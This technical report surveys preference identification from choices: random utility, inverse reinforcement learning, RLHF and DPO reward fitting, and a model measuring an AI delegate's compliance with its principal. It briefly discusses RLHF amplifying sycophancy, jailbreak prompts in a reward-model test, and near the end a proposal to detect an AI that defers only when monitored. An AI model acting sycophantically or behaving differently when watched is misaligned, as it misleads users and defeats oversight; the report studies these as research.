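A researcher can restore uniqueness by ruling out some orderings in advance, but when there are many options, only a small share of the orderings can remain. *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice* (Chambers and Turansick, 2024) proves that with n options, at most (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 2 orderings can remain. That allows 50 of the 120 orderings of five options, and 1,794 of the 362,880 orderings of nine, which is less than half a per cent. The limit comes from counting the independent probabilities in a complete record and adding one. Staying below the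 limit doesn't guarantee uniqueness, since Fishburn's example uses only four orderings when the limit is 18. The rotations of a single ordering, such as the three portfolio orderings that produced a cycle, do have a unique distribution.

Another approach places the options on a line, for example from safest to riskiest. It then allows only orderings that can be arranged in a sequence where each pair of options changes places at most once. Apesteguia and colleagues proved in 2017 that at most one distribution of this kind fits any given data. Turansick shows that in Fishburn's example, the line a, b, c, d selects Mix 1 and the line a, b, d, c selects Mix 2. The choices are the same in both cases, so which mix is selected depends on the line the researcher assumed.

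Sometimes no distribution of this kind fits. Caradonna and Turansick therefore offer a more general rule that selects exactly one distribution for any data that fit random utility. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) describes Suleymanov's rule, which also does this and makes the order of the lower options independent of the order of the upper ones. Suleymanov's rule would give each of Fishburn's four orderings a probability of one quarter. Such rules help researchers report results consistently, but researchers can never use choice frequencies to show that a rule picked the wrong distribution, because the rules work for all data that random utility can explain.

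A richer set of options can distinguish Mix 1 from Mix 2. Suppose the agent chooses among four lotteries, each with an even chance of two prizes: a or c, a or d, b or c, and b or d. An agent with the ordering a-b-c-d picks the lottery over a and c, and one with b-a-d-c picks the lottery over b and d. Mix 1 therefore produces only those two choices, while Mix 2 produces only the other two. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that choices among lotteries identify the whole distribution of utility functions if every draw obeys expected utility theory. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) shows by example that uniqueness can fail without that assumption. Uniqueness may return under weighted utility, a generalisation of expected utility, if every draw favours lotteries with better chances of better prizes.

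Varying the attributes of the options can also help. If a researcher raises portfolio B's return in small steps and leaves A alone, the share of choices that moves to B at each step is the share of draws that require a premium of that size to choose B. To learn how attitudes to return, risk and fees are correlated across draws, the researcher must vary all three attributes in combination. These methods work only if the distribution of the agent's tastes stays the same when the numbers in the prompt change.

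### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning extends these questions to sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function and an agent learns to earn as much reward as it can. In the inverse problem, an observer tries to recover the reward function from the agent's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) uses the example of a drone that probes an enemy radar to find out what the radar is optimising.

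From perfectly optimal behaviour, an observer can infer only that each action was at least as good as the alternatives. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies that condition. Because only the order of the utilities matters, Krishnamurthy considers a single best estimate useless and estimates a set of utility functions instead.

Most work on learning rewards from people assumes instead that they choose imperfectly, by the Boltzmann rule:

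p(a in state s) = exp(θQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(θQ(s, b)).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over all available actions. A θ of zero means choosing at random, and a very large θ means almost always choosing the best action. This is the logit model with scores θQ, so it has the same scale problem. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, note that scaling the reward has the same effect as changing the temperature, 1/θ.

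Imperfect choices can reveal more about preferences than perfect ones. Suppose a person values the worst of three outcomes at 0, the middle one at 2 and the best at 10. A robot must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst. The gamble is worth 5, so the robot should take it. But if the person always chooses the better outcome, the robot learns only the order of the outcomes from those choices, and the middle one could be worth 8.

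Now suppose the person follows the Boltzmann rule with a θ of 0.25. They pick the best outcome over the middle one 88 per cent of the time, and the middle one over the worst 62 per cent of the time. The logarithms of the odds are 2 and 0.5, so the upper gap is four times the lower one. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 10 for the best, the middle outcome must be worth 2. The robot does not need to know θ, because it cancels in the ratio of the gaps. Knox and colleagues prove a related result for people who compare short stretches of behaviour by total reward. If these people never make errors, even unlimited comparisons may not identify a reward function that leads to the right behaviour.

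### When the noise model is wrong

The robot's calculation assumes that θ is the same for both comparisons. People may find some pairs harder to compare than others, as with the bicycle and the pony. Suppose the middle outcome is still worth 2, but θ is 1 when the person compares it with the worst outcome and 1/16 when they compare it with the best, because they find the best outcome hard to imagine. The two rates then change places, and the person picks the middle outcome over the worst 88 per cent of the time and the best over the middle 62 per cent of the time. A robot that assumes a constant θ concludes that the middle outcome is worth 8 and chooses it over the gamble.

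More answers to the same two questions would only make the robot more confident in its mistake. Asking the person to choose between the best and worst outcomes could reveal the mistake, because the robot's model predicts that the person will pick the best outcome 92 per cent of the time. But if the person's θ for that pair is 0.25, the prediction will be correct and the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

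Choice frequencies can also mislead about the strength of a preference when tastes vary. Suppose an agent values A one unit more than B in 70 per cent of draws, and B ten units more than A in the other 30 per cent. On average it values B more, by 2.3 units, but it chooses A more than twice as often. A logit model fitted to these choices would show a moderate preference for A. That estimate of strength depends on the model's assumption that noise has the same distribution for both options, which the choice frequencies alone do not establish.

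### Goals, mistakes and beliefs

The Boltzmann rule assumes that mistakes are random and that large ones are rare, but many human mistakes are systematic. If someone who wants to save money buys something online every evening, an analyst using the rule will infer that the person strongly wants to make these purchases.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, how general this problem is. They describe behaviour as the output of a planner, meaning a procedure that turns a reward function into actions. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any reward function at all, some planner would produce that behaviour from it. Three extreme explanations always fit:

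- The planner is perfectly rational, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
- The planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner always chooses the worst action, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

No further observation of behaviour can separate these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are among the simplest, so we cannot reject them for being contrived. A few extra lines turn a program that reproduces the person's behaviour into any of the three. The explanation we want also has to specify which actions were mistakes, so it will probably be longer. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions that cannot come from behaviour, for instance that an action the person later regrets was a mistake.

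People infer each other's wishes fairly well, so inferring preferences from choices is not hopeless despite the argument. They do so by assuming that others think much as they do, which is an assumption about the planner, the process that turns preferences into choices. This assumption is harder to justify for a language model.

Random utility models also make an assumption about the planner, the process that turns preferences into choices. The general form treats all variation in choices as changes in taste, while a model with one fixed utility function and added errors treats it as mistakes. The two can give the same choice probabilities but imply different behaviour for an assistant. Suppose a person picks A on 70 per cent of days and B on the rest. If the B choices are mistakes, the assistant should always pick A, but if the person wants B on those days, the assistant should ask each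 day.

False beliefs cause similar problems, but here a better model of choice can help. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach treasure quickly and prefers a path that goes left, wrongly believing that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right. A learning algorithm that has the correct map and models the person as knowing it too will infer that the left edge itself carries a large reward.

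Marklund and Van Roy's alternative scores a path by the rewards along it plus the person's estimate of the rewards still to come. The learner fits both parts, so the estimate can account for the mistaken belief about the left edge while the reward function stays correct. They prove that this works for a broad class of preferences, assuming that the person prefers one path to another exactly when they prefer the futures they imagine following from each. This assumption rules out mistakes other than false beliefs, so the result can separate goals from beliefs without contradicting Armstrong and Mindermann.

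### What other data can add

Several choices in one session can distinguish the two mixes in Fishburn's example. Suppose a researcher asks about {a, b} and {c, d} in the same conversation. If the agent keeps its ordering throughout, an agent that chooses a will also choose c under Mix 1 and d under Mix 2. If the agent draws a new ordering for every choice, the two answers will be independent and will not reveal the pairing.

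A language model computes its second answer from text that includes the first, so an association between the two might come from the wording of the conversation instead of a stable ordering. To avoid this, a researcher can have the model write several texts about all four options, then copy each text into many separate runs and ask one question per run. This is impossible with people. If the model nearly always picks a and c after some texts, and b and d after others, the evidence favours Mix 1. Writing the text may have created the ordering, so the result applies only to answers that follow such reasoning.

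Reasoning text can also help separate tastes from beliefs, for instance by showing whether a model's ranking of cities follows the population figures it writes down. But the written reasons may not be the ones that determined the answer. A stronger test is to change a figure in the text, let the model continue from there, and see whether its choice changes.

People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, so their response times are evidence of how strong it is. Response times are much less useful for a language model that answers with a single token, because it does roughly the same computation whichever option it chooses.

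Logits remove sampling error and give probabilities too small to estimate from samples. At temperature 1, however, the difference between two logits is the log odds, which a researcher could also learn from unlimited answers to the same prompt. Logits from separate prompts therefore cannot determine either the noise scale or Fishburn's pairing.

The logits alone also do not show what kind of quantity they measure. A gap of 0.85 between A and B might reflect a mild preference for A, a prediction that 70 per cent of people would answer A, or 70 per cent confidence that A is the better investment for the user. Changing the prompt can provide some evidence about which it is. If the researcher adds that 90 per cent of investors in a survey chose B, a prediction about people should shift towards B. A preference need not shift, although it might if the model treated the survey as evidence about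 which portfolio is better.

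## Learning rewards from human comparisons

Developers infer preferences from choices on a large scale when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer fits a reward model, a network that scores each output, to these choices and then trains the language model to produce outputs with high scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the fitting step as estimating a random utility model. This model is single-scale, meaning that each output has one score shared by all annotators.

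### From comparison to reward to policy

Write r(x, y) for the score of output y to prompt x, and σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The Bradley-Terry model gives y a probability of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) of beating y′. The developer picks the scores that minimise

−Σ log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where the sum runs over all comparisons, y₁ is the output the annotator picked and y₂ is the other one. A comparison adds 0.13 to this loss if the picked output scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this logistic regression on reward differences. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes nothing, so a score of 3 on one prompt need not mean a better output than a score of 2 on another.

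Next, the developer trains the language model to earn a high average reward, minus τ times a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The best policy, as derived earlier, is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A developer can also skip this training, draw N outputs from the reference model and return the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N.

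Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the derivation:

1. Solve the policy formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = τ log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + τ log Z(x).
2. Subtract the rewards of two outputs to the same prompt, so that Z(x) cancels.
3. Put this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model on it directly.

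DPO avoids fitting a reward model but still assumes a single scale, so it has the same difficulty as RLHF when annotators disagree.

### A minority with strong preferences

The earlier example of an agent with varying tastes also applies to a group. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators value output a over output b by 1, and 30 per cent value b over a by 10, so average utility is again higher for b, by 2.3. If everyone chooses by the logistic formula, the larger group chooses a over b 73.1 per cent of the time and the smaller group almost never does, so a is chosen in 51.2 per cent of all comparisons. The fitted reward is therefore higher for a, by log(0.512/0.488), or about 0.05.

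The table changes only how strongly the smaller group prefers b.

| Smaller group's preference for b | Comparisons a wins | Fitted reward, a minus b | Average utility, a minus b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 52.6% | 0.10 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 51.2% | 0.05 | −2.3 |
| 100 | 51.2% | 0.05 | −29.3 |

Once the smaller group nearly always picks b, a stronger preference for b cannot change its answers. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar example to show that the loss to the population has no upper limit. It also shows that, when the differences between outputs are normally distributed, the pooled fit gives more weight to annotators whose choices vary more, so people with firm preferences count least.

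A small τ amplifies small differences in reward. Suppose the reference model produces a and b equally often, and the reward for a is 0.05 higher. The trained model then produces a 51 per cent of the time if τ is 1 and 99 per cent of the time if τ is 0.01. Shapira and colleagues analyse the same amplification for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. If the fitted reward is slightly higher on average for agreeing with the user than for correcting them, even weak optimisation makes the language model agree more often than it did before training.

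### Why the pooled fit follows the Borda count

With more than two outputs, the pooled fit can even overrule a majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards rank outputs by their Borda count, which is an output's average win rate against the others. The reason lies in the condition for the best fit. For every output a,

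Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b),

where both sums run over the other outputs b and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons that a wins against b. Adding a half to each side extends the left-hand sum to include a itself. That sum is then the same increasing function of the score for every output, so the output with the higher total win rate must have the higher score.

Take three outputs and two groups of annotators who never make mistakes:

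| Group | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 per cent | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose annotators compare three outputs, a, b and c, equally often. Output a beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time and has by far the highest average utility. But b wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with a and all of its comparisons with c. Its average win rate is therefore 70 per cent, against 60 per cent for a, so the reward model ranks b first. If annotators had never seen c, the reward model would rank a first. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward always depends on how often each output appears in the comparisons, unless the model fits the win rates exactly.

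The larger group could restore *a* to first place by claiming to prefer *c* to *b*, which would cut *b*'s average win rate to 40 per cent. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

The pooled fit ranks outputs by average utility when annotators' departures from the average are independent across outputs and have the same distribution for each. This is the single-scale assumption, and it fails in the paper's example of a chatbot for college applicants, which asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Because most users come from richer families and would slightly prefer other content, RLHF trains the chatbot to leave the information out, even though it matters a great deal to a few.

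### Noise, disagreement and aggregation

A win rate of 51.2 per cent leaves open how noisy each annotator is, how much annotators differ from one another, and how a developer should combine their preferences. Discussions of RLHF often treat these three questions as one.

Random utility models can describe noise as variation among one person's utility draws, and disagreement as variation between people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the variation in each annotator's answers on a theme with a random baseline for that person. Most annotators varied less than their baseline. Inconsistency was a matter of degree, though, so there was no separate group of bad annotators to remove.

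Random utility models do not settle how to combine different people's preferences. A developer who knew the exact distribution of utilities in the first example would still have to choose between a, which more people prefer, and b, which has the higher average utility. Possible rules include using the Borda count, maximising average utility and protecting the worst-off group, and each needs a moral or political defence.

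Average utility also needs a common unit, because choices alone cannot distinguish a strong preference from low noise. If the smaller group preferred b by only 1 but had a tenth of the noise, it would give the same answers, and average utility would favour a by 0.4. On a related problem, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does not treat the scale it fits as a measure of annotation noise, since disagreement can also come from vague tasks or real differences in taste.

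### What single comparisons leave out

If each anonymous annotator makes only one comparison, the data contain only an average win rate for each pair. Without repeated answers from the same person, a developer cannot tell whether an even split comes from people guessing or from two equally sized groups with firm, opposite preferences.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about who answered, no M-estimator can reliably estimate how much the reward gap between two outputs varies across people. M-estimators include most practical learning methods. Two comparisons from each person are enough to make the estimate possible. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) also considers letting annotators decline to choose, which can separate forced guesses from preferences. Repeated questions and abstentions together reveal more than either does alone.

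Rankings of three or more outputs also link several judgements by one person. The researcher in the earlier example ranked the candidates x, y, z for one post and z, y, x for another, so the pairwise choices split evenly on every pair. Full rankings would show that y always comes in the middle. Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise choices cannot identify the distribution of preferences among annotators and that rankings of at least three outputs are needed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Chidambaram and colleagues with the argument for richer feedback. A ranking still gives only an order, so inferring strength of preference from it requires a model of noise.

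### Remedies and what they need

| Method | Data beyond single comparisons | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of reward models | Several comparisons from each identified annotator | Annotators fall into a few types |
| Distributional reward | None | Each output's utility varies independently |
| Sign estimator | None | Utilities spread symmetrically around their average |
| Response times | The time each choice took | All annotators are equally cautious |
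| Rankings | Three or more outputs ranked by one person | A noise model links rankings to strength |
| Direct ratings | A stated strength of preference | Ratings are comparable |

Siththaranjan and colleagues replaced the single score for each output with a distribution of scores. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's training data did not show which standard applied to each pair. The researchers then checked whether the model ranked harmful answers above harmless ones for jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get past a chatbot's safety training.

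| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its lowest 1 per cent | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributions detected the mixed standards. In a version with normal distributions, the outputs explained 89 and 77 per cent of the variation in utility when the researchers used each half of the data separately, but only 53 per cent when they used both together. The reward model became safer only when they judged each output by the low end of its distribution, which is a decision about how to combine conflicting standards. The method also could not help with output b in the two-output example, because a single win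 rate cannot determine both an average and a spread.

The sign estimator changes only the loss. It chooses scores whose order agrees with as many of the annotators' choices as possible, rather than scores that match the win rates. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the order of average utilities if individual utilities spread symmetrically around the average. Under symmetry, the majority in each pair favors the output with the higher average utility, and outputs with equal averages each win half the time. In the example with three outputs, the sign estimator would rank a first. It would still pick a over b in the two-output example, where the smaller group's strong preference makes the distribution asymmetric.

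Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini played each person and judged 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63 degrees with the standard loss to 41 with the sign estimator. The share of pairs ranked differently from the true average fell from about 12 per cent to 8, although the simulated preferences were not symmetric. A mixture with two types of annotator beat the standard loss, but adding a third or more made it worse, and the sign estimator beat every mixture without using data on who had answered. Since one language model played all 200 people, they may disagree less than real annotators would.

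*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the speed of each choice as evidence of how strong the preference is. In the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence that drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the utility gap v. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a boundary at distance k from the start. The probability of choosing the better option is σ(2kv), so the choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model. With k = 1/2, the model reproduces the choices in the two-output example, and the smaller group would decide in about a fifth of the larger group's average time.

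Their estimator counts each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time, and averages the results. With the right weights, the average equals the population's mean utility gap, even if each person answers only once. The researchers estimate the boundary mainly from the fastest answers. They tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a payment today and a larger one later. At the largest sample size, the cosine similarity between the estimated and target preferences was 0.998, compared with about 0.993 for Bradley-Terry. These correspond to angles of roughly 3.6 and 6.5 degrees.

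This was a simple task with two attributes. Reading two long chatbot answers could take much longer than deciding between them. The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary, so a hasty annotator would appear to have strong preferences. Standard datasets do not record response times, though Echenique and colleagues note that collecting them would cost almost nothing.

Developers could also ask annotators directly how much better one output is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers need to do this because training improves some answers at the expense of others, and a simple comparison counts removing a dangerous medical error and fixing a spelling mistake as one win each. They collected more than 25,000 judgements from five annotators, who stated how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. This took the annotators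 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing the better answer.

In one test, two language models differed on only three prompts, and annotators also said which model they preferred overall. A version of DPO trained on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary DPO. In full training, the two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often, in 51.6 and 51.1 per cent of held-out pairs respectively. Weighting the pairs by the amounts raised these figures to 56.7 and 52.8 per cent. Ordinary DPO did better on style.

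Ratings again raise the problem of finding a common unit across annotators. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that annotators' average scores in an aesthetic rating task ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and that the share of scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. The annotators' rankings agreed more closely when they compared pairs than when they gave ratings. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which gives someone who cares intensely about everything the same influence as someone who hardly cares. They can do this because they aim to serve one developer's preferences rather than weigh different people's interests.

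### Doing without a score

A more radical response is to stop scoring outputs individually. A general preference model predicts which of two outputs would win, so it can represent cyclic preferences. Nash learning from human feedback then searches for a policy whose outputs win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. Voting theorists call the same rule maximal lotteries.

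The three portfolios from the start of the report show the difference. A beats B 70 per cent of the time, B beats C 70 per cent, and C beats A 60 per cent. A has the highest average win rate, 55 per cent, so a reward model ranks it first. Without a penalty for diverging from the reference model, RLHF would always produce A, which loses to C most of the time. Nash learning produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and this mixture wins exactly half its comparisons with each portfolio.

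Random utility already allows this cycle, so a general preference model goes further only when it represents cycles that violate the triangle inequalities.

Nash learning would not help the minority in the two-output example. Output a wins 51.2 per cent of comparisons, so the Nash policy always produces a.

### How much average utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure a method's worst-case loss by its distortion. This is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the case where that ratio is largest. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that every annotator follows the Boltzmann rule with the same θ, where a higher θ means less noise.

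If each person makes one comparison and there are many outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (θ/2) × (1 + e^(−θ)) / (1 − e^(−θ)).

D is close to 1 when choices are very noisy and close to θ/2 when they are not. Less noise makes the problem worse because very noisy choices change almost in proportion to the utility gap, so averaging the choices nearly averages the utilities, whereas choices with little noise give little information about the size of the gap.

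The two-output example comes close to this limit. Dividing its utilities by 10 and setting θ to 10 leaves the choices unchanged. Output a then gives the larger group 0.1 and the smaller group 0, for an average of 0.07. Output b gives the larger group 0 and the smaller group 1, for an average of 0.30. Picking a instead of b therefore lowers average utility by a factor of 4.3, and D is 5.0.

| Method | No limit on distance from the reference model | With a limit |
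|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about θ for large θ, at most 2D | Can grow exponentially with θ |

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) gives the bound of 2D, which improves on an earlier bound that grew with the square of θ. Without a limit on distance, RLHF's guarantee is therefore at worst half as good as Nash learning's.

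The exponential result needs an unusual set of comparisons. In the construction by Gölz and colleagues, nearly all comparisons involve an output c that the reference model almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks a and b in the wrong order. The limit on distance from the reference model then prevents the trained model from producing c, so it produces the worse of a and b. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared outputs come from the reference model itself.

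*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers only the average over the whole population, not subgroups. In the two-output example, the smaller group gets nothing. With response times, Echenique and colleagues can in theory recover average utility itself, which brings the distortion down to 1. All these figures describe worst cases. Typical losses in utility are probably smaller, as suggested by the sign-estimator experiment, where the standard loss function misranked about 12 per cent of pairs.

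### The case for keeping Bradley-Terry

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model does not need accurate probabilities. If the aim is to find the best output, the model only has to rank outputs correctly, and any increasing transformation of the true reward does that. The argument works for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores.

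It is weaker for training with a penalty, where the size of the gaps between rewards matters. Suppose the reference model produces three outputs equally often and τ is 1. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 lead to a policy that produces the best output 67 per cent of the time, while rewards of 0, 1 and 10 raise this to more than 99.9 per cent. The order of outputs within each prompt also cannot settle Whitfill and Slocum's trade-off between a medical error on one prompt and a spelling mistake on another.

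The defence also assumes that there is one right order. That is reasonable when annotators share the same preferences and differ only through noise, and Bradley-Terry may then be good enough. When their preferences differ, the usual checks can miss the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. In the two-output example, a reward model that favours output a by 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, and no other model could predict new comparisons more accurately. The harm to the smaller group would appear only if someone separately measured how the trained model's behaviour affected that group.

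## Measuring whether an AI delegate follows its principal

A developer who has trained a language model on many people's comparisons still does not know whose preferences the model will follow when it chooses for one person. Economists would call that person the principal and the AI delegate the agent. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes shopping by AI agents this way. The agent cannot observe what the user wants, and its developers' design choices also affect what it buys.

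*A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) proposes a way to use choice probabilities to estimate how often a delegate follows its principal and what the delegate prefers when it does not.

### Compliance and similarity of preferences

In Suleymanov's Luce Alignment Model, the delegate chooses by the principal's logit rule with probability α and otherwise by a logit rule of its own:

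p(a, M) = α × u(a)/u(M) + (1 − α) × v(a)/v(M).

Here u(a) is the weight of option a under the principal's rule, v(a) is its weight under the AI's own rule, and u(M) and v(M) are the total weights of the options on menu M. Suleymanov calls α the delegate's compliance and uses "alignment" for the similarity between u and v.

A delegate's compliance, α, is separate from how closely its own tastes match the principal's. If α is 1, the delegate serves the principal perfectly even if its own tastes are the exact opposite. If α is 0, it ignores the principal, but serves them just as well if its tastes happen to be the same. The difference matters when the principal's tastes change, because only the compliant delegate will adjust.

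As long as α and the weights are the same on every menu, this mixture is a random utility model in the broad sense. It resembles the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models, except that one component belongs to a known person.

### How a third option reveals the mixture

Suppose the principal's weights for options a, b and c are 6, 3 and 1, the AI's own weights are 1, 3 and 6, and α is one half.

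| Menu and rule | a | b | c | Odds of a against b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, principal's rule | 0.667 | 0.333 | – | 2 |
| {a, b}, AI's own rule | 0.25 | 0.75 | – | 0.33 |
| {a, b}, delegate | 0.458 | 0.542 | – | 0.85 |
| {a, b, c}, principal's rule | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 |
| {a, b, c}, AI's own rule | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| {a, b, c}, delegate | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 1.17 |

Under each rule, the odds of choosing a over b are the same on both menus, but the delegate's overall odds rise from 0.85 to 1.17 when c is added, which violates IIA. The delegate chooses c 60 per cent of the time when it follows its own rule, but only 10 per cent of the time when it follows the principal's. Adding c therefore raises the share of a or b choices made by the principal's rule from 50 to 69 per cent, and under that rule the delegate chooses a more often than b.

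A researcher who has observed both the principal's choices and the delegate's can find α by trying different values. For each value, the researcher multiplies the principal's choice probabilities by it and subtracts the results from the delegate's probabilities. If the value is correct, the remainder should come from the AI's own logit rule, so the odds of a against b should be the same on both menus. With a trial value of 0.25, the remaining odds are 0.64 for the pair and 0.89 for the full menu, but with 0.5 they are one third for both.

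The calculation can also be done directly. Write p for the delegate's probabilities, h for the principal's, M for the full menu and N for the pair. Then

α = [p(a, M) p(b, N) − p(b, M) p(a, N)] / [p(a, M) h(b, N) + h(a, M) p(b, N) − p(b, M) h(a, N) − h(b, M) p(a, N)].

The numerator is zero when the delegate's odds do not change. Here it is 0.052 and the denominator is 0.104, so α is one half. For the full menu, subtracting half the principal's probabilities from the delegate's and doubling the result gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which are the AI's own weights divided by ten.

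Suleymanov proves that this works whenever the delegate's choices violate IIA. If they satisfy IIA but differ from the principal's, α must be zero. If the delegate's choices are identical to the principal's, the delegate may be fully compliant or may simply share the principal's tastes. Giving it a second principal with different tastes would show which.

The method needs a lot of data. In the example, 2,000 answers per menu from the delegate would determine α to within about 0.1 if the researcher knew the principal's exact probabilities. But a human principal might make only 20 choices from each menu. Sampling error in those choices alone would give the estimate a standard error of about 0.6, too large to be useful for a quantity between zero and one. Using more menus would help, and so would fitting one set of weights to all the principal's choices.

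### When only the delegate's choices are visible

A shop or a regulator may see what a delegate buys without knowing what its principal would have bought. Suleymanov proves that four options are still enough to recover both sets of weights for almost all parameter values, as long as the delegate's choices violate IIA. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) notes that three options do not always identify a mixture of two logit models.

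In Suleymanov's example, the principal's weights for a, b, c and d are 1, 2, 4 and 5, the AI's own weights are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and α is 0.75. The researcher sees only the resulting choice probabilities and proceeds as follows:

1. Give a a weight of 1 under both rules, and guess the principal's weight k for b.
2. For each menu M that contains a and b, calculate g(M) = k × p(a, M) − p(b, M). If the guess is right, the principal's rule picks b exactly k times as often as a, so its contribution cancels. Only the AI's own rule is left, and 1/g(M) is proportional to v(M), the total of the AI's own weights on that menu.
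3. Check that these totals add up. The total for {a, b, c, d} plus the total for {a, b} must equal the total for {a, b, c} plus the total for {a, b, d}.

With k = 2, the values of 1/g(M) are 8 and 6 on one side and 7.33 and 6.67 on the other, so both sides sum to 14. The AI's own weight for b, 0.8, passes the same check, because the argument also works with the two rules swapped. A third value, 1.34, passes by coincidence. The researcher can discard it because it implies a level of compliance that is either impossible or inconsistent with the results for c and d.

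Since the two rules are interchangeable, the researcher cannot tell from the data which belongs to the principal. The delegate might follow the principal 75 per cent of the time, or the principal might have the other tastes and be followed 25 per cent of the time. One reliable fact about the principal, such as a preference for d over a, would settle the question in this example. Without it, the researcher can still measure how different the two sets of tastes are.

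A delegate that completely ignores its principal will not violate IIA, because it always uses the same rule. Finding no violations in a delegate's choices therefore does not show that it follows its principal.

Suleymanov also suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory with compliance in ordinary use, to detect an AI that defers only when monitored. The comparison would be convincing only if the prompts, menus and principals were the same in both settings. Otherwise a fall in α could come from harder tasks or vaguer instructions.

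### Other ways to get the same pattern

The violation of IIA that reveals a mixture can occur even when the delegate always follows its principal. Suppose the commuter from the two-bus example favours cars on 60 per cent of days and buses on the rest. The choices of a delegate that followed those tastes would be a mixture of two logit rules. An analyst who saw only the delegate's choices could report 60 per cent compliance and a hidden taste for buses, although both tastes are the commuter's. Observing the commuter's own choices would prevent this mistake, because they also violate IIA, and Suleymanov's model requires the principal's choices to satisfy it.

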